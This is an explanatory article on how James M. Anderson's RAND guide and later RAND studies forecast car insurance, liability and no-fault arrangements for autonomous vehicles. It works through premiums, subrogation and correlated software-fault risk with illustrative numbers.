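# James M. Anderson and RAND on car insurance for self-driving vehicles

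## The RAND guide and the insurance system it described

*Autonomous Vehicle Technology: A Guide for Policymakers* is a report on self-driving cars that the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization, published in 2014 and revised in 2016. James M. Anderson led the project and wrote the guide with his RAND colleagues Nidhi Kalra, Karlyn D. Stanley, Paul Sorensen, Constantine Samaras and Oluwatobi A. Oluwatola. Their main subject was the autonomous vehicle, a car that can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, with no human paying attention. They covered its likely effects on safety, congestion, land use and fuel consumption, as well as state laws, communications, safety standards and liability.

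Anderson and colleagues made their forecasts about insurance in the guide's chapters on liability and on policy, as it has no chapter on insurance itself. They expected fewer crashes, lower premiums, less blame on drivers and more liability for manufacturers. They also thought the case would grow stronger for no-fault insurance, in which crash victims claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash.

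Nobody could yet buy an autonomous vehicle when Anderson and colleagues wrote the guide. Google's test cars had driven more than 500,000 miles by themselves, and a few states, including Nevada, Florida and California, had passed laws on the technology. Anderson and colleagues advised policymakers to permit it once it was better than the average human driver. They thought that regulating aggressively before more was known would probably do more harm than good.

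### Editions and method

RAND soon replaced the first version of the guide with RR-443-1, which corrected several errors about state laws, none of which affected the findings. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2016) is the later revision, RR-443-2, in which Anderson, Kalra and colleagues again covered the liability of drivers, insurers and manufacturers. The insurance figures and the interviews date from the 2014 text.

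The research consisted of a literature review and interviews with 30 stakeholders, held by telephone or in person between January 28 and October 2, 2013. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a list of questions, including one about the policy risks or gaps that interviewees anticipated in insurance law. The interviewees included carmakers, parts suppliers, developers of self-driving systems, telecommunications companies and state motor-vehicle officials. Insurers had little input, and the comments from their industry in the appendix seem to come from a single executive. The team did not model premiums or analyze claims, so the insurance forecasts rest mostly on legal and economic reasoning, with some evidence from the interviews of how people in the industry saw the same questions.

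### Anderson's related work

In the guide's acknowledgments, Anderson traces his interest in traffic safety to *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later argued that the law could place liability on whichever party can avoid the costs of an accident most cheaply, whether or not that party is morally to blame.

In his own 2007 article, Anderson argued that an economic analysis of tort, the law that requires people who wrongfully harm others to pay for the harm, has no determinate answer without a theory of which factors count as costs and benefits. Anderson and colleagues applied this thinking to cars using the example of a speed limit. If manufacturers built cars that could not exceed 30 miles per hour, the rate of fatal crashes would almost surely fall, yet people ordinarily blame such crashes on drivers rather than on the manufacturers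 of faster cars. To that extent, blaming drivers is a convention that can change.

In *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, Kalra, Anderson and Wachs (2009) had already predicted lower insurance costs for drivers and greater liability for manufacturers, and the guide repeats their conclusion almost word for word. In 2010 Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen J. Carroll published a retrospective on no-fault car insurance in the United States. No-fault insurance had cost more than its supporters expected.

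Two later projects brought in more people from the insurance industry. The RAND Institute for Civil Justice held a workshop in San Francisco on July 14, 2017, for insurers, reinsurers, lawyers, regulators, carmakers and consumer representatives. Anderson, Kalra and colleagues (2018) published the proceedings as *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. Stanley, Grisé and Anderson (2020) then interviewed 43 experts from 35 organizations for a full report, *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance*. The American Insurance Association, a trade body, and The Travelers Companies, an insurer, paid for part of that study. Their funding is relevant to its main finding, that the existing insurance system should be flexible enough to accommodate autonomous vehicles.

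### Two scales of automation

The guide and the 2020 report use different scales for the levels of automation. Anderson and colleagues used a 0-to-4 scale that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued in 2013. Stanley and colleagues used the current 0-to-5 scale, which the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) created and NHTSA has since adopted.

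| Level | NHTSA scale in the 2014 guide | SAE scale in the 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver controls everything | The driver performs all driving tasks |
| 1 | One or more functions work automatically, each on its own | The car assists with either steering or speed |
| 2 | At least two functions work together; the driver watches the road | The car assists with both steering and speed; the driver watches the road |
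| 3 | The car drives in some conditions; the driver must be available, with comfortable time to take over | The car drives in some conditions; the driver must take over on request |
| 4 | The car drives for a whole trip; nobody need be available to take over | The car does all the driving in certain circumstances; nobody need pay attention in them |
| 5 | No such level | The car does all the driving in all circumstances |

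A driverless taxi that works only in one city is at Level 4 on the SAE scale because it can't drive everywhere. On the older scale, Level 4 was the highest level, and there was no separate level for a car that can drive anywhere.

The guide also uses "autonomous" more broadly than Stanley and colleagues, who reserve the word for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 and call those at lower levels "automated." Its "autonomous vehicle technology" includes crash warnings and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Some of the safety gains that Anderson and colleagues expected would therefore come from cars that people still drive.

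### How American car insurance works

Most claims after a crash depend on negligence. Drivers have a duty to take reasonable care, and a driver who injures someone by breaking that duty must pay for the injury. The RAND guide gives the example of a man who is too lazy to repair his defective brakes and then hits a pedestrian. A court would probably find him negligent, because leaving the brakes unrepaired was unreasonable. Many crashes are less clear, and "reasonable" is a vague standard.

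In practice, courts decide few of these cases. Insurance adjusters, who investigate claims and decide what their companies will pay, settle most of them with informal rules. For example, adjusters presume that a driver who runs into the back of another car is at fault. They can then work out who owes what without a general inquiry into what a reasonable driver would have done. This works because each car has a driver whose conduct can explain the crash.

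Tort law applies strict liability to a few activities that it treats as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives. People who carry out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Strict liability plays little part in ordinary driving.

States require drivers to carry insurance because a right to damages is worth little against a driver who cannot pay. According to the guide, New Hampshire was the only exception in 2014. Americans spent roughly $157 billion on car insurance in 2009. To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their severity, or average cost. In a hypothetical example, if five policyholders in 100 make a claim each year and the average claim costs $6,000, the expected loss is $300 per policy. The insurer then adds its expenses and profit.

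Private owners usually insure their cars through a personal policy. A company with many vehicles can buy fleet insurance, a single policy that covers all of them, or self-insure, which means setting money aside to pay its own losses.

Each state sets its own car insurance requirements and approves insurers' rates. Stanley and colleagues thought this made some sense because tort law, too, is mainly a matter for the states. State regulation also limits how freely an insurer can reward a safer car, and Anderson and colleagues noted in 2014 that varying state rules on pricing might get in the way of discounts for self-driving technology. California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, is especially awkward because it makes insurers base car premiums chiefly on the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, and all but the mileage describe a human driver. One point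 Anderson and colleagues took from the 2017 workshop was that autonomous vehicles might be difficult to insure in California unless the state changed that law.

Twelve states had no-fault insurance when the guide came out. Crash victims in those states claim from their own insurers and may sue another driver only if their injuries pass a threshold. Some states set the threshold in dollars, often at $5,000, and others describe it in words. In Pennsylvania, people who accept a limit on their right to sue when they buy insurance must later show a "serious" injury: death, serious impairment of a body function, or permanent serious disfigurement. Supporters of no-fault wanted to avoid the difficulty of deciding who caused each crash. They also expected it to reduce litigation and to pay victims even where nobody was legally at fault.

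### One crash under three kinds of claim

A simple crash between two human drivers shows how these systems move money. Suppose Dana stops at a red light and Lee drives into the back of her car. Dana's injuries cost $20,000 to treat, an illustrative sum that excludes damage to the cars. Both drivers have enough insurance to cover the treatment.

In a state that relies on fault, Dana claims from Lee's insurer. The adjuster applies the rule about rear-end crashes, presumes that Lee was at fault, and pays Dana $20,000 from Lee's third-party coverage, the part of a policy that pays other people for harm the policyholder is liable for. Dana's insurer pays nothing, and Lee's premium will probably rise. If Lee insists that Dana reversed into him, she may have to wait for her money while the insurers, or eventually a court, work out what happened.

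In a no-fault state, Dana sends the same bills to her own insurer, which pays the $20,000 from her first-party coverage, the part of a policy that covers the policyholder's own losses. She does not have to show that Lee was at fault, and Lee's insurer owes her nothing at this stage. Whether she can also sue Lee depends on where she lives. Her $20,000 in bills is well above a $5,000 threshold for suing, but under a test like Pennsylvania's, the same injury might not count as serious if she recovers fully.

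The loss can also move from one insurer to the other after Dana has been paid. Suppose she lives in a fault state but has bought first-party medical coverage. Her own insurer pays the $20,000 promptly and, where state law allows, takes over her claim against Lee and asks Lee's insurer for the same amount. Lawyers call this subrogation, which means that an insurer recovers its payment from another party that was legally responsible. If Lee's insurer pays in full, it bears the whole loss, just as it would have if Dana had claimed from it directly. If the two companies agree that Lee was 75 percent to blame, Lee's insurer pays $15,000 and Dana's bears the other $5,000.

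The responsible party may also be a manufacturer. Suppose that Lee braked in time but a defect in the new brakes stopped them from working. Lee might not have been negligent, and the claim would be for product liability, a manufacturer's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. An insurer that had already paid Dana could try to recover the $20,000 from the manufacturer, but it would have to prove the defect, and the rear-end rule would not help it do that. Paying engineers and lawyers could easily use up much of the $20,000. Stanley and colleagues think companies that run large fleets may be better placed to bring such claims because they have the size and the expertise. If Lee's car had been driving itself and Lee had been using the system properly, Dana might have had no at-fault driver to sue.

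## How the guide reasoned about premiums, fault and manufacturers' costs

Human error causes the great majority of crashes, so Anderson and colleagues forecast in the RAND guide that cars that take over more of the driving should crash less often. Insurers would then pay fewer claims and could charge drivers lower premiums. In 2010 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, had estimated that nearly a third of crashes and deaths might be avoided if every car had forward-collision and lane-departure warnings, blind-spot assistance and adaptive headlights. Anderson and colleagues expected self-driving cars to do better than these simpler aids, partly because 39 percent of crash deaths in 2011 involved a driver who had used alcohol.

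Anderson and his RAND colleagues had little direct evidence of how safe self-driving cars were. Google's cars had driven 500,000 miles without a crash caused by the automation. But Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year and had 5.3 million crashes in 2011, or about one for every 570,000 miles, so an average human driver could easily have matched Google's record.

Insurers might speed up adoption by offering discounts. Some in Europe already took 20 percent off the premium for a car with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, though it was unclear whether the carmaker paid part of the discount. Most drivers would still wait a long time, since new safety features have historically taken about 30 years to reach 95 percent of registered cars.

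Anderson and colleagues thought that crashes might eventually become so rare that nobody needed specialized car insurance. Health insurance and homeowner's liability insurance could then cover the injuries, as they do after bicycle crashes. The researchers did not know how rare crashes would have to be for this to make sense. Dropping specialized car insurance would also require large changes to state law and insurance markets, and they thought it unlikely in the near term.

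### From driver error to product defect

People blame most crashes on drivers because drivers control their cars. Anderson and colleagues expected this blame to weaken roughly in proportion to how much control the car appears to have. A driver who ignores a lane-departure warning is still plainly driving, but it would seem odd to call a driver negligent if he had been properly using an autopilot when his car hit another. Carmakers had earlier resisted air bags partly because they feared that legal responsibility for crashes would shift from drivers to them.

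Owners probably would not face strict liability either, because the technology would arrive gradually and judges would have time to get used to it. Courts could in theory still impose it by treating the use of an autonomous vehicle as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. A hobbyist who took a home-built self-driving car onto public roads might be more likely to face strict liability.

A victim with no driver to blame may sue the manufacturer, but must then show a defect. Anderson and colleagues expected more disputes over whether a car's design was unsafe or the manufacturer had given enough warning than over badly built cars, such as one with a severed cable. Some courts judge a design by whether it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test could hurt manufacturers if buyers overestimate what their cars can do. Wireless connections may add to manufacturers' duties,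 because a company that can see a fault in its data and warn every owner at once has little excuse for not doing so.

Some crashes would raise new questions about fault. If most cars brake automatically for pedestrians, people may step into the road as confidently as they put an arm between closing elevator doors, and may be hit by one of the few models without this feature. Letting them recover damages would push carmakers to add it, but would also give pedestrians less reason to be careful.

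### A fall in costs and a transfer of costs

Premiums can fall because crashes cost less or because somebody else pays for them. Some invented numbers show the difference.

Suppose the owner of a conventional car makes 0.04 claims a year and the average claim costs $20,000. The expected loss is $800 a year. Suppose an autonomous vehicle produces only 0.01 claims a year, but they cost $40,000 each, perhaps because the remaining crashes are serious. Expensive parts could also raise the average. A technology executive told Anderson and colleagues that repairing a fender with a sensor in it might cost $5,000. The expected loss for the autonomous vehicle is $400 a year. If manufacturers bear 80 percent of that and add it to the price of the car, the owner's insurer has only $80 left to cover.

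| | Conventional car | Autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per year | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average claim | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $800 | $400 |
| Amount in the owner's premium | $800 | $80 |
| Amount in the price of the car | $0 | $320 |

Leaving aside insurers' expenses and profit, the premium falls by 90 percent while the total cost of crashes falls by 50 percent. Anyone who judged the technology's safety by premiums would think it almost twice as effective as it was. Of the $720 drop in the premium, $400 is a real saving and $320 is a cost the owner now pays through the price of the car.

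In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, the law professor Smith (2017) expected the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs. Using rough estimates that assumed every car on the road was automated, he thought the industry's share would be large but not extraordinary.

Manufacturers' share of crash costs could grow in dollars as well as in proportion. In the table, manufacturers pay nothing for crashes today. If they instead paid 5 percent of the $800, their cost would be $40 per car each year, and an increase to $320 would be eightfold even though crash costs had halved. With an 80 percent share, they would pay less than the original $40 only if crash costs fell by about 94 percent. Marchant (2020) also warned that the value of manufacturers' liability might rise while crashes fell. He expected juries to be particularly harsh on cars that use exotic artificial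 intelligence. He also expected them to award more frequent and larger punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer on top of compensating the victim.

### Why shared faults are hard to insure

Anderson and colleagues saw a limit to how far premiums could fall. Automation might eliminate most minor crashes and leave a few terrible ones, especially if cars traveled faster and closer together. Insurers find it much easier to estimate the cost of common small losses than of rare large ones. A programming error could be worse because it might affect many cars at once.

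An insurer that covers 10,000 cars, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim during the year, can expect an average of 100 claims. If the cars crash independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of claims typically strays from that average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10. The insurer can be almost certain of receiving between 70 and 130 claims.

Now suppose the only danger is a software fault that has a 1 percent chance of appearing during the year and would make every car crash. The expected number of claims is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 995 (10,000 times the square root of 0.01 × 0.99). On average, all 10,000 owners make a claim in one year out of 100, and nobody does in the other 99.

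At $40,000 a claim, the expected loss is $4 million a year in both cases. An insurer with independent risks could cover a bad year with about $5.2 million. For the shared fault it would need $400 million, and it would have to charge customers for holding that much capital. If the insurer covered a million independent cars, the standard deviation would drop from 10 percent of the expected number of claims to 1 percent, but with a shared fault it stays at almost ten times the expected number, however many cars the insurer covers.

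Real cars would fall somewhere between these extremes, but even slight dependence would make the number of claims much less predictable. If the correlation between any two cars' claims were just 0.01, the standard deviation for 10,000 cars would be about 100 instead of 10. Manufacturers would have an advantage if they could reach their cars wirelessly, because they may be able to correct a fault or stop the cars after the first few crashes.

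### Liability and delay

Anderson and colleagues worried that liability would make manufacturers slow to sell technology that could save lives. A manufacturer may have to pay for crashes that its system fails to prevent, but it receives nothing from the strangers the system saves. The guide's example was an automatic braking system that prevents 80 percent of a certain type of crash and does no harm the rest of the time. Victims of the other 20 percent could argue that the system was defective because it had not worked. A manufacturer that left the system out might face fewer lawsuits, although none of those crashes would be prevented. Victims have also sued carmakers for leaving out safety technology, with mixed success.

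In 2012 Marchant and Rachel Lindor had warned that such lawsuits could doom autonomous vehicles even if they were safer overall. Uncertainty about the law could cause further delay, because manufacturers may not want to sell the cars until courts have settled how liability works, and courts can do that only after victims have brought claims.

The guide also responds to this worry by noting that drivers already pay for crashes through their premiums. If manufacturers become liable instead, they can raise car prices, and owners will in effect buy crash insurance from the manufacturer. Manufacturers could also insure themselves against large claims, and one developer told Anderson and colleagues that the shift was an "insurable risk."

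In the example above, $320 a year for ten years would add $3,200 to the price of the car, ignoring interest. The owner would save $7,200 in premiums over the same period and end up $4,000 better off. This is still a problem for the manufacturer because buyers see the higher price first. Smith pointed out that they may not compare the overall costs of owning each car, so a conventional car could look cheaper when it is not.

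The price might also rise by more than the premium falls. Many drivers have too little insurance to pay for a serious injury, so victims or their families bear some of the cost. A manufacturer can usually pay more, so its prices would include losses that no driver's premium covers now. Product-liability lawsuits are also slower and more expensive than ordinary crash claims, and the $320 doesn't cover lawyers or expert witnesses.

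Smith distinguished a company's exposure to liability, or what it will actually have to pay, from its uncertainty about the amount. A company that can predict its costs can include them in its prices, but one that can't may wait or charge enough to cover a very bad outcome, and insurers may reject it or demand higher premiums. Passing on the cost works well when the cost is large but predictable. It works less well for a shared software fault, which might lead to no claims for years and then thousands.

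### Selling transport as a service

Anderson and colleagues borrowed Smith's idea that a manufacturer might keep ownership of its cars and sell the use of them. The manufacturer could then write contracts that limited its liability to customers and controlled how they used the cars, although a contract with a passenger does not bind an injured pedestrian.

The manufacturer, or a car-sharing company, could also insure its customers and keep the surplus as crash rates fell. For example, it might include $800 a year for crashes in its charges, the price of insuring a conventional car. If crashes cost it only $400, it would keep the other $400 until competitors forced its prices down. It would also have a direct reason to prevent crashes, since it would pay for each one.

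In his 2017 article, Smith added that a service would spare customers a large initial payment and let the company change its prices as it learned more about its liability. A driverless taxi company can raise its fares from one month to the next, whereas a manufacturer that sells a car has to guess years of future claims when it makes the sale.

A manufacturer that insured its own cars would probably still want outside insurance against the largest losses. If all its cars ran the same software, a single fault could lead to claims across the whole fleet. An insurer that covers many makes could use premiums from the others to pay those claims, but the manufacturer would have only the premiums from its own cars.

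### Reasons for holding back

If private insurers would not provide that cover, Congress could create what Anderson and colleagues called a reinsurance backstop. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, and under this plan the federal government would take on part of their risk. The model was the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Congress passed because terrorism insurance had become much harder to obtain after the September 11 attacks.

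Legislators could instead keep liability with owners by deciding that a human is always in control. A person could let the car drive but would remain responsible for any crash, regardless of any evidence about what the car was doing. In the earlier example, the whole $400 would stay in the owner's premium, which would fall by 50 percent instead of 90, and the price of the car would not rise. One manufacturer the researchers interviewed seemed to favor this approach. It would preserve the existing insurance system and reduce the risk to carmakers, but it would need new legislation.

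Anderson and colleagues did not recommend either measure at that stage, nor did they recommend a federal limit on manufacturers' liability, though Congress had passed such limits for nuclear power, vaccines and small aircraft. They were not convinced that liability was enough of a problem to justify intervening. Tort law compensates victims, encourages manufacturers to make safer products and gives people a recognized way to prove that someone has wronged them. Weakening it might be a poor way to subsidize a new technology, and a statute would have to define which technologies deserved protection. Regulators would also have trouble writing standards detailed enough to replace lawsuits while the technology was changing quickly.

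Anderson and his colleagues preferred to let courts compare the expected costs of an autonomous vehicle with those of a human-driven car. They acknowledged a drawback. Suppose a manufacturer sells a system that prevents 70 percent of crashes when more work would have raised the figure to 90 percent. If a court compares the system with a human driver, the manufacturer may escape liability for crashes it could have prevented. But if the court compares it with the better version, the manufacturer may wait to sell the system until the work is complete, and people will die in the meantime. They left open which costs and benefits courts should count.

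### Tort theory and claims practice

By 2020 there was also the question of how quickly liability would shift. Stanley and colleagues began with Calabresi's idea of the party that can avoid a crash at the lowest cost. With a conventional car, that was arguably the driver. At Levels 4 and 5, the manufacturer determines how the car reacts to traffic and hazards, so holding the person inside liable would do very little to deter crashes.

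The economist Ronald Coase had argued that it would not matter who was liable if people could bargain without cost. Liable drivers would pay extra for safer cars, so manufacturers would have as much reason to build them as if they were liable themselves. Stanley and colleagues thought this assumed too much about real bargaining. They added that it is hard to blame someone who reasonably relied on the car, and that a manufacturer can better afford to compensate a badly injured victim. The case is less clear for fleets, because an operator that sends its cars out in weather the manufacturer has told it to avoid could have prevented the crash more easily than the manufacturer.

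The way claims are handled gave them reasons to expect a slower change. American police record more than 6.3 million crashes in a typical year, and injured people rarely seek money from anyone except the other driver's insurer. Insurers have the adjusters, lawyers and relationships with repair shops to handle these claims, while manufacturers lack them and have no experience with 50 state systems of insurance regulation. Owners would still need insurance for hail, falling branches and broken windows.

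Manufacturers may nevertheless become better than insurers at pricing the risk. Insurers know a lot about how people drive, but that knowledge is less useful when software does the driving and the manufacturer holds the data. Stanley and colleagues thought manufacturers might sell insurance with their cars, perhaps with an established insurer handling the claims.

Costs could also reach manufacturers through subrogation. In the example, the owner's insurer would pay out an average of $400 a year and recover $320 from the manufacturer. Its net cost would be $80, the same as if victims had claimed from the manufacturer directly. The owner would keep dealing with the same insurance company, and might not connect the lower premium with the higher price of the next car.

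The full $320 would shift from owners' premiums to manufacturers only if every claim were worth pursuing. An insurer might pursue a manufacturer over a $500,000 injury but pay a $2,000 repair bill itself. The cost of small claims would stay in owners' premiums until insurers and manufacturers found a cheaper way to settle them.

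## What no-fault claims and expert interviews showed

No-fault insurance could make small claims cheaper to settle, because the victim's own insurer pays without proof of a defect. In the RAND guide, Anderson and colleagues thought it might become more attractive as responsibility for crashes moved away from drivers. A victim with no driver to sue would get money for her bills without waiting for a lawsuit against the manufacturer.

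No-fault would also keep car owners financially responsible for crashes, so insurers and the other businesses that deal with crashes could carry on much as before. Anderson and colleagues called these businesses the "crash economy." They added that manufacturers might be less likely to face the extra liability that could slow the technology's introduction. They did not recommend no-fault, which they thought might be politically unrealistic.

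### Lawsuits against manufacturers

Existing no-fault laws offer manufacturers less protection than this suggests. The RAND guide describes them as limiting lawsuits against other drivers, a group that doesn't include carmakers. In Pennsylvania, drivers can accept a limit on their right to sue for pain and suffering, but the statute explicitly preserves their full rights against companies that design, build or repair vehicles if a defect caused the injury.

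Suppose faulty software makes an autonomous vehicle hit a Pennsylvania driver who has accepted the limit on lawsuits. She breaks her wrist but recovers fully. Her own insurer pays her medical bills, and she can still sue the manufacturer for pain and suffering. If a careless human driver had caused the same injury, she probably could not sue that driver for it.

Manufacturers might still face fewer lawsuits, since a victim whose bills are already covered has less reason to hire a lawyer. But to protect manufacturers reliably, a legislature would have to extend the limit to claims against them. That would come close to the statutory limit on liability that Anderson and colleagues had declined to recommend.

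### Why no-fault became expensive

In the 1970s many policymakers expected no-fault to replace ordinary car insurance. They thought fewer lawsuits and limits on payments for pain and suffering would lower premiums. In *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (RAND, 2010), Anderson, Heaton and Carroll compared costs in no-fault states with costs elsewhere over time. They found that premiums and claim costs had both grown faster under no-fault, mainly because of medical costs.

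Injury costs under no-fault were 12 percent higher than under fault-based insurance in 1987 and 73 percent higher in 2004, according to *No-Fault Automobile Insurance's Fall from Popularity Caused by Increased Medical Costs* (2010), RAND's news release about the study. The ratio of no-fault to fault-based costs therefore rose from 1.12 to 1.73, an increase of 54 percent in 17 years, or about 2.6 percent a year.

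Anderson and his co-authors thought that people with no-fault policies used more specialized kinds of treatment. They also found some evidence that medical prices rose faster in no-fault states. Car insurers in those states were also more likely to pay bills that health insurers would have paid elsewhere.

Meanwhile, no-fault lost much of its advantage in avoiding disputes, as no-fault and fault-based states became more alike in how often people sued, how much they received for pain and suffering, and how many made excessive claims. Stanley and colleagues cite research by the Insurance Research Council, an industry body, which found that by 2013 injury claims against other drivers were more frequent in Florida than in most fault-based states. Florida drivers were paying for no-fault coverage that did not prevent many of the claims it was supposed to replace.

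Some of the higher cost may have shifted from health insurance to car insurance. Insurance Journal (2010) noted that Anderson and his co-authors did not measure how much no-fault moved costs among car insurers, health insurers and medical providers. If a car insurer pays a $20,000 hospital bill that a health insurer would otherwise have paid, car insurance becomes more expensive but the treatment costs the same.

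Michigan's experience suggests that transfers were only part of the explanation. It was the only state that required unlimited medical coverage in every policy. Between 2000 and 2006, the cost of this coverage rose from $141 to $277 per insured vehicle, while injury costs nationwide remained stable, according to RAND's *Reducing Michigan Auto Insurance Rates*. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Medical Costs of No-fault Automobile Insurance* estimated that medical claims cost the state's car insurers 57 percent more than claims from similar crashes elsewhere. Patients received more treatment, providers charged more for it, and average premiums were 17 percent higher.

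The Citizens Research Council of Michigan also found that no-fault paid claims more quickly, which may have helped victims get treatment sooner. This supports the guide's main argument, which was about quick payment rather than lower premiums.

States with and without no-fault differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much no-fault added to costs. A better test is what happens when a state repeals it. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) uses household spending data to compare changes in states that altered their laws with changes in states that did not. Spending on car insurance fell by 12 percent after repeal. That is good evidence that no-fault had made car insurance more expensive, but households may have paid some of the difference through health insurance or out of pocket.

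### The savings RAND had forecast

RAND had earlier published a much more favorable forecast. In *The Effects of a Proposed No-Fault Plan*, Carroll and Abrahamse (1996) used a random sample of crash victims compensated in 1992 to estimate that a no-fault plan proposed for California would have cut the cost of compensating injuries by 21 to 54 percent. If premiums changed in proportion to these costs, the average driver would have paid 11 to 29 percent less. The two ranges imply that injuries accounted for a little over half of the average premium.

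California's plan would have abolished all lawsuits over crash injuries. No-fault states let people with serious injuries sue, so they were paying for both no-fault benefits and a good deal of litigation. The 1996 estimate and the 2010 findings are therefore about different systems, even though Carroll worked on both. The 1992 claims also predated the growth in medical treatment.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, had a more basic objection to an earlier RAND report, which relied on claims 34 insurers had closed during two weeks in 1987. The group argued that samples of closed claims contain too many small claims and too few large ones, especially when the average claim is growing. No-fault increases what insurers pay on larger claims, so such a sample makes it look cheaper than it is. The 1996 sample also consisted of people who had already received compensation, so it may have had the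 same weakness.

No-fault's cost record does not rule it out for autonomous vehicles. In the earlier example, crashes cost $800 a year for a conventional car and $400 for an autonomous one. Suppose half of the $400 pays for injuries, and no-fault raises that half by 73 percent. The total would be $546, which is still below $800, but more than a third of the $400 saving would be lost.

### The states that use it

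In 2020 Stanley and colleagues counted 12 no-fault states and Puerto Rico, the same number of states as in the 2014 guide. The states were Florida, Hawaii, Kansas, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Utah. Kentucky, New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose whether to accept limits on their right to sue.

Michigan made the largest recent change. A 2019 law ended the requirement to buy unlimited medical coverage, and from July 2020 drivers could choose cheaper policies with a limit. The state also restricted what medical providers could charge car insurers. Costs have since fallen, though drivers in Detroit still pay very high rates. Florida's legislature voted in 2021 to repeal no-fault, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill.

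### Whether no-fault would make cars less safe

Experts who spoke to Stanley and colleagues were more worried about safety than about medical costs. If victims collect from their own insurers and no one then seeks payment from the manufacturer, a manufacturer whose cars often crash pays no more than one whose cars rarely do. One expert thought no-fault would "let manufacturers off the hook" for unsafe vehicles.

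Subrogation could solve this problem if insurers used it often enough. In the example, the manufacturer was responsible for $320 of the $400 in yearly crash costs. Suppose a better sensor would halve the number of crashes and add $100 a year to the cost of the car. It is worth having, because it prevents $200 of losses. The manufacturer's decision depends on how much insurers recover:

| Share of the $320 that insurers recover | Manufacturer's cost without the sensor | Manufacturer's cost with it | Saving to set against $100 |
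|---|---|---|---|
| All | $320 | $160 | $160 |
| Half | $160 | $80 | $80 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A manufacturer that considers only its liability will fit the sensor if insurers recover everything, but not if they recover half. If insurers found small claims too expensive to pursue, the manufacturer would have too little reason to prevent minor crashes. State law can also limit what insurers recover. Pennsylvania, for example, generally bars them from recovering their medical payments from what an injured person wins in a lawsuit.

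A legislature that adopted no-fault for autonomous vehicles could give insurers a clear right to recover from manufacturers. Insurers already settle most fault disputes with one another through arbitration, and a similar arrangement with manufacturers might make smaller claims worth pursuing.

Stanley and colleagues note that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash-test ratings have led to measurable improvements in cars since 1995. They cite this in support of the experts' objection, because it shows that carmakers respond to incentives. But the ratings do not make anyone liable, so they also suggest that carmakers can have a strong incentive to improve safety without the threat of lawsuits.

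### What interviewees expected in 2013

The interviews for the RAND guide were more useful on premiums than on no-fault. The technology executive who gave the figure of $5,000 for a fender with a sensor expected insurance costs to rise at first because of repairs, then fall as crashes became less common. She thought that in the longer run the industry would have to prove that its technology reduced crashes, and that the kinds of crashes might also change.

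The one insurance executive whose views on premiums appear in the appendix broadly agreed. He thought repair costs would matter in the short run but manufacturers could reduce them by designing and installing the equipment differently. He also pointed out that owners might need more coverage for theft and for damage unrelated to collisions, since expensive sensors make a car more costly to replace.

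Another technology executive estimated that short-range radio, which lets cars warn one another of danger, would save about $380 per vehicle each year in insurance. Anderson and colleagues reported the figure without a calculation, so it is hard to assess. A navigation company executive was less optimistic about devices that track how people drive, because the equipment cost almost as much as the discount it earned.

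The interviewees predicted the direction of several changes, but only one interviewee came from the insurance industry. The 2017 workshop included more insurers, and data was one of their main concerns. Anderson and colleagues concluded that insurers would need information from autonomous vehicles to set prices and judge risks. They also expected manufacturers with powerful brands to hesitate to admit fault after a crash. If so, even a strong subrogation claim could take a long time to settle. Hacking was another concern, and the proceedings called for research to measure how autonomous vehicles would affect coverage.

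### What experts expected in 2018 and 2019

Stanley and colleagues asked more directly which insurance models would work. They invited 38 participants, and three declined. Between October 2018 and June 2019 they interviewed 43 experts from 35 organizations by telephone, including insurers, carmakers, regulators, consumer groups and lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants. They then tabulated the answers from 22 American interviews, counting each interview once even if several people took part. The percentages in their report correspond to these numbers:

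| Insurance model | Likely to succeed | Unlikely to succeed | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet insurance | 14 (64%) | 0 | 8 (36%) |
| State no-fault | 5 (23%) | 9 (41%) | 8 (36%) |
| Self-insurance by manufacturers | 5 (23%) | 0 | 17 (77%) |
| National no-fault | 0 | 16 (73%) | 6 (27%) |

The interviewers chose participants for their involvement in the subject, so the percentages do not measure opinion across the industry. The interviews are better evidence of the practical problems experts foresaw, but they cannot show how much any of these models would cost.

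The choice of participants matters more because two of the study's funders, the American Insurance Association and Travelers, also provided experts for it. Insurers have an interest in the conclusion that the existing system can adapt. But carmakers' representatives shared that view, which makes it harder to dismiss as the sponsors' opinion.

State no-fault insurance had more support than the written summary suggests. Stanley and colleagues reported that a majority of experts rejected it, but that majority was nine of the 14 interviews that produced an answer. Some manufacturers were enthusiastic, and one interviewee called it a "remarkably good idea." Under no-fault, if a crash involved software and parts from several companies, the victim would not have to work out which one was responsible. Insurance experts complained about fraud and high premiums, which is consistent with no-fault's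 cost record.

Stanley and colleagues also noted that state no-fault would not require new legislation, but this is true only in states that already have it. The other 38 would have to pass a law, and what one insurer called people's "visceral reaction" to no-fault would make that difficult.

National no-fault had no support. It was modeled on the federal program for people injured by certain childhood vaccines, who must file a claim with the program before they can sue. An official called a special master decides each claim. Experts thought Congress was unlikely to create such a system for cars and doubted that the federal government could run it. They also noted that injuries from crashes vary much more than those from vaccines, which are fairly similar.

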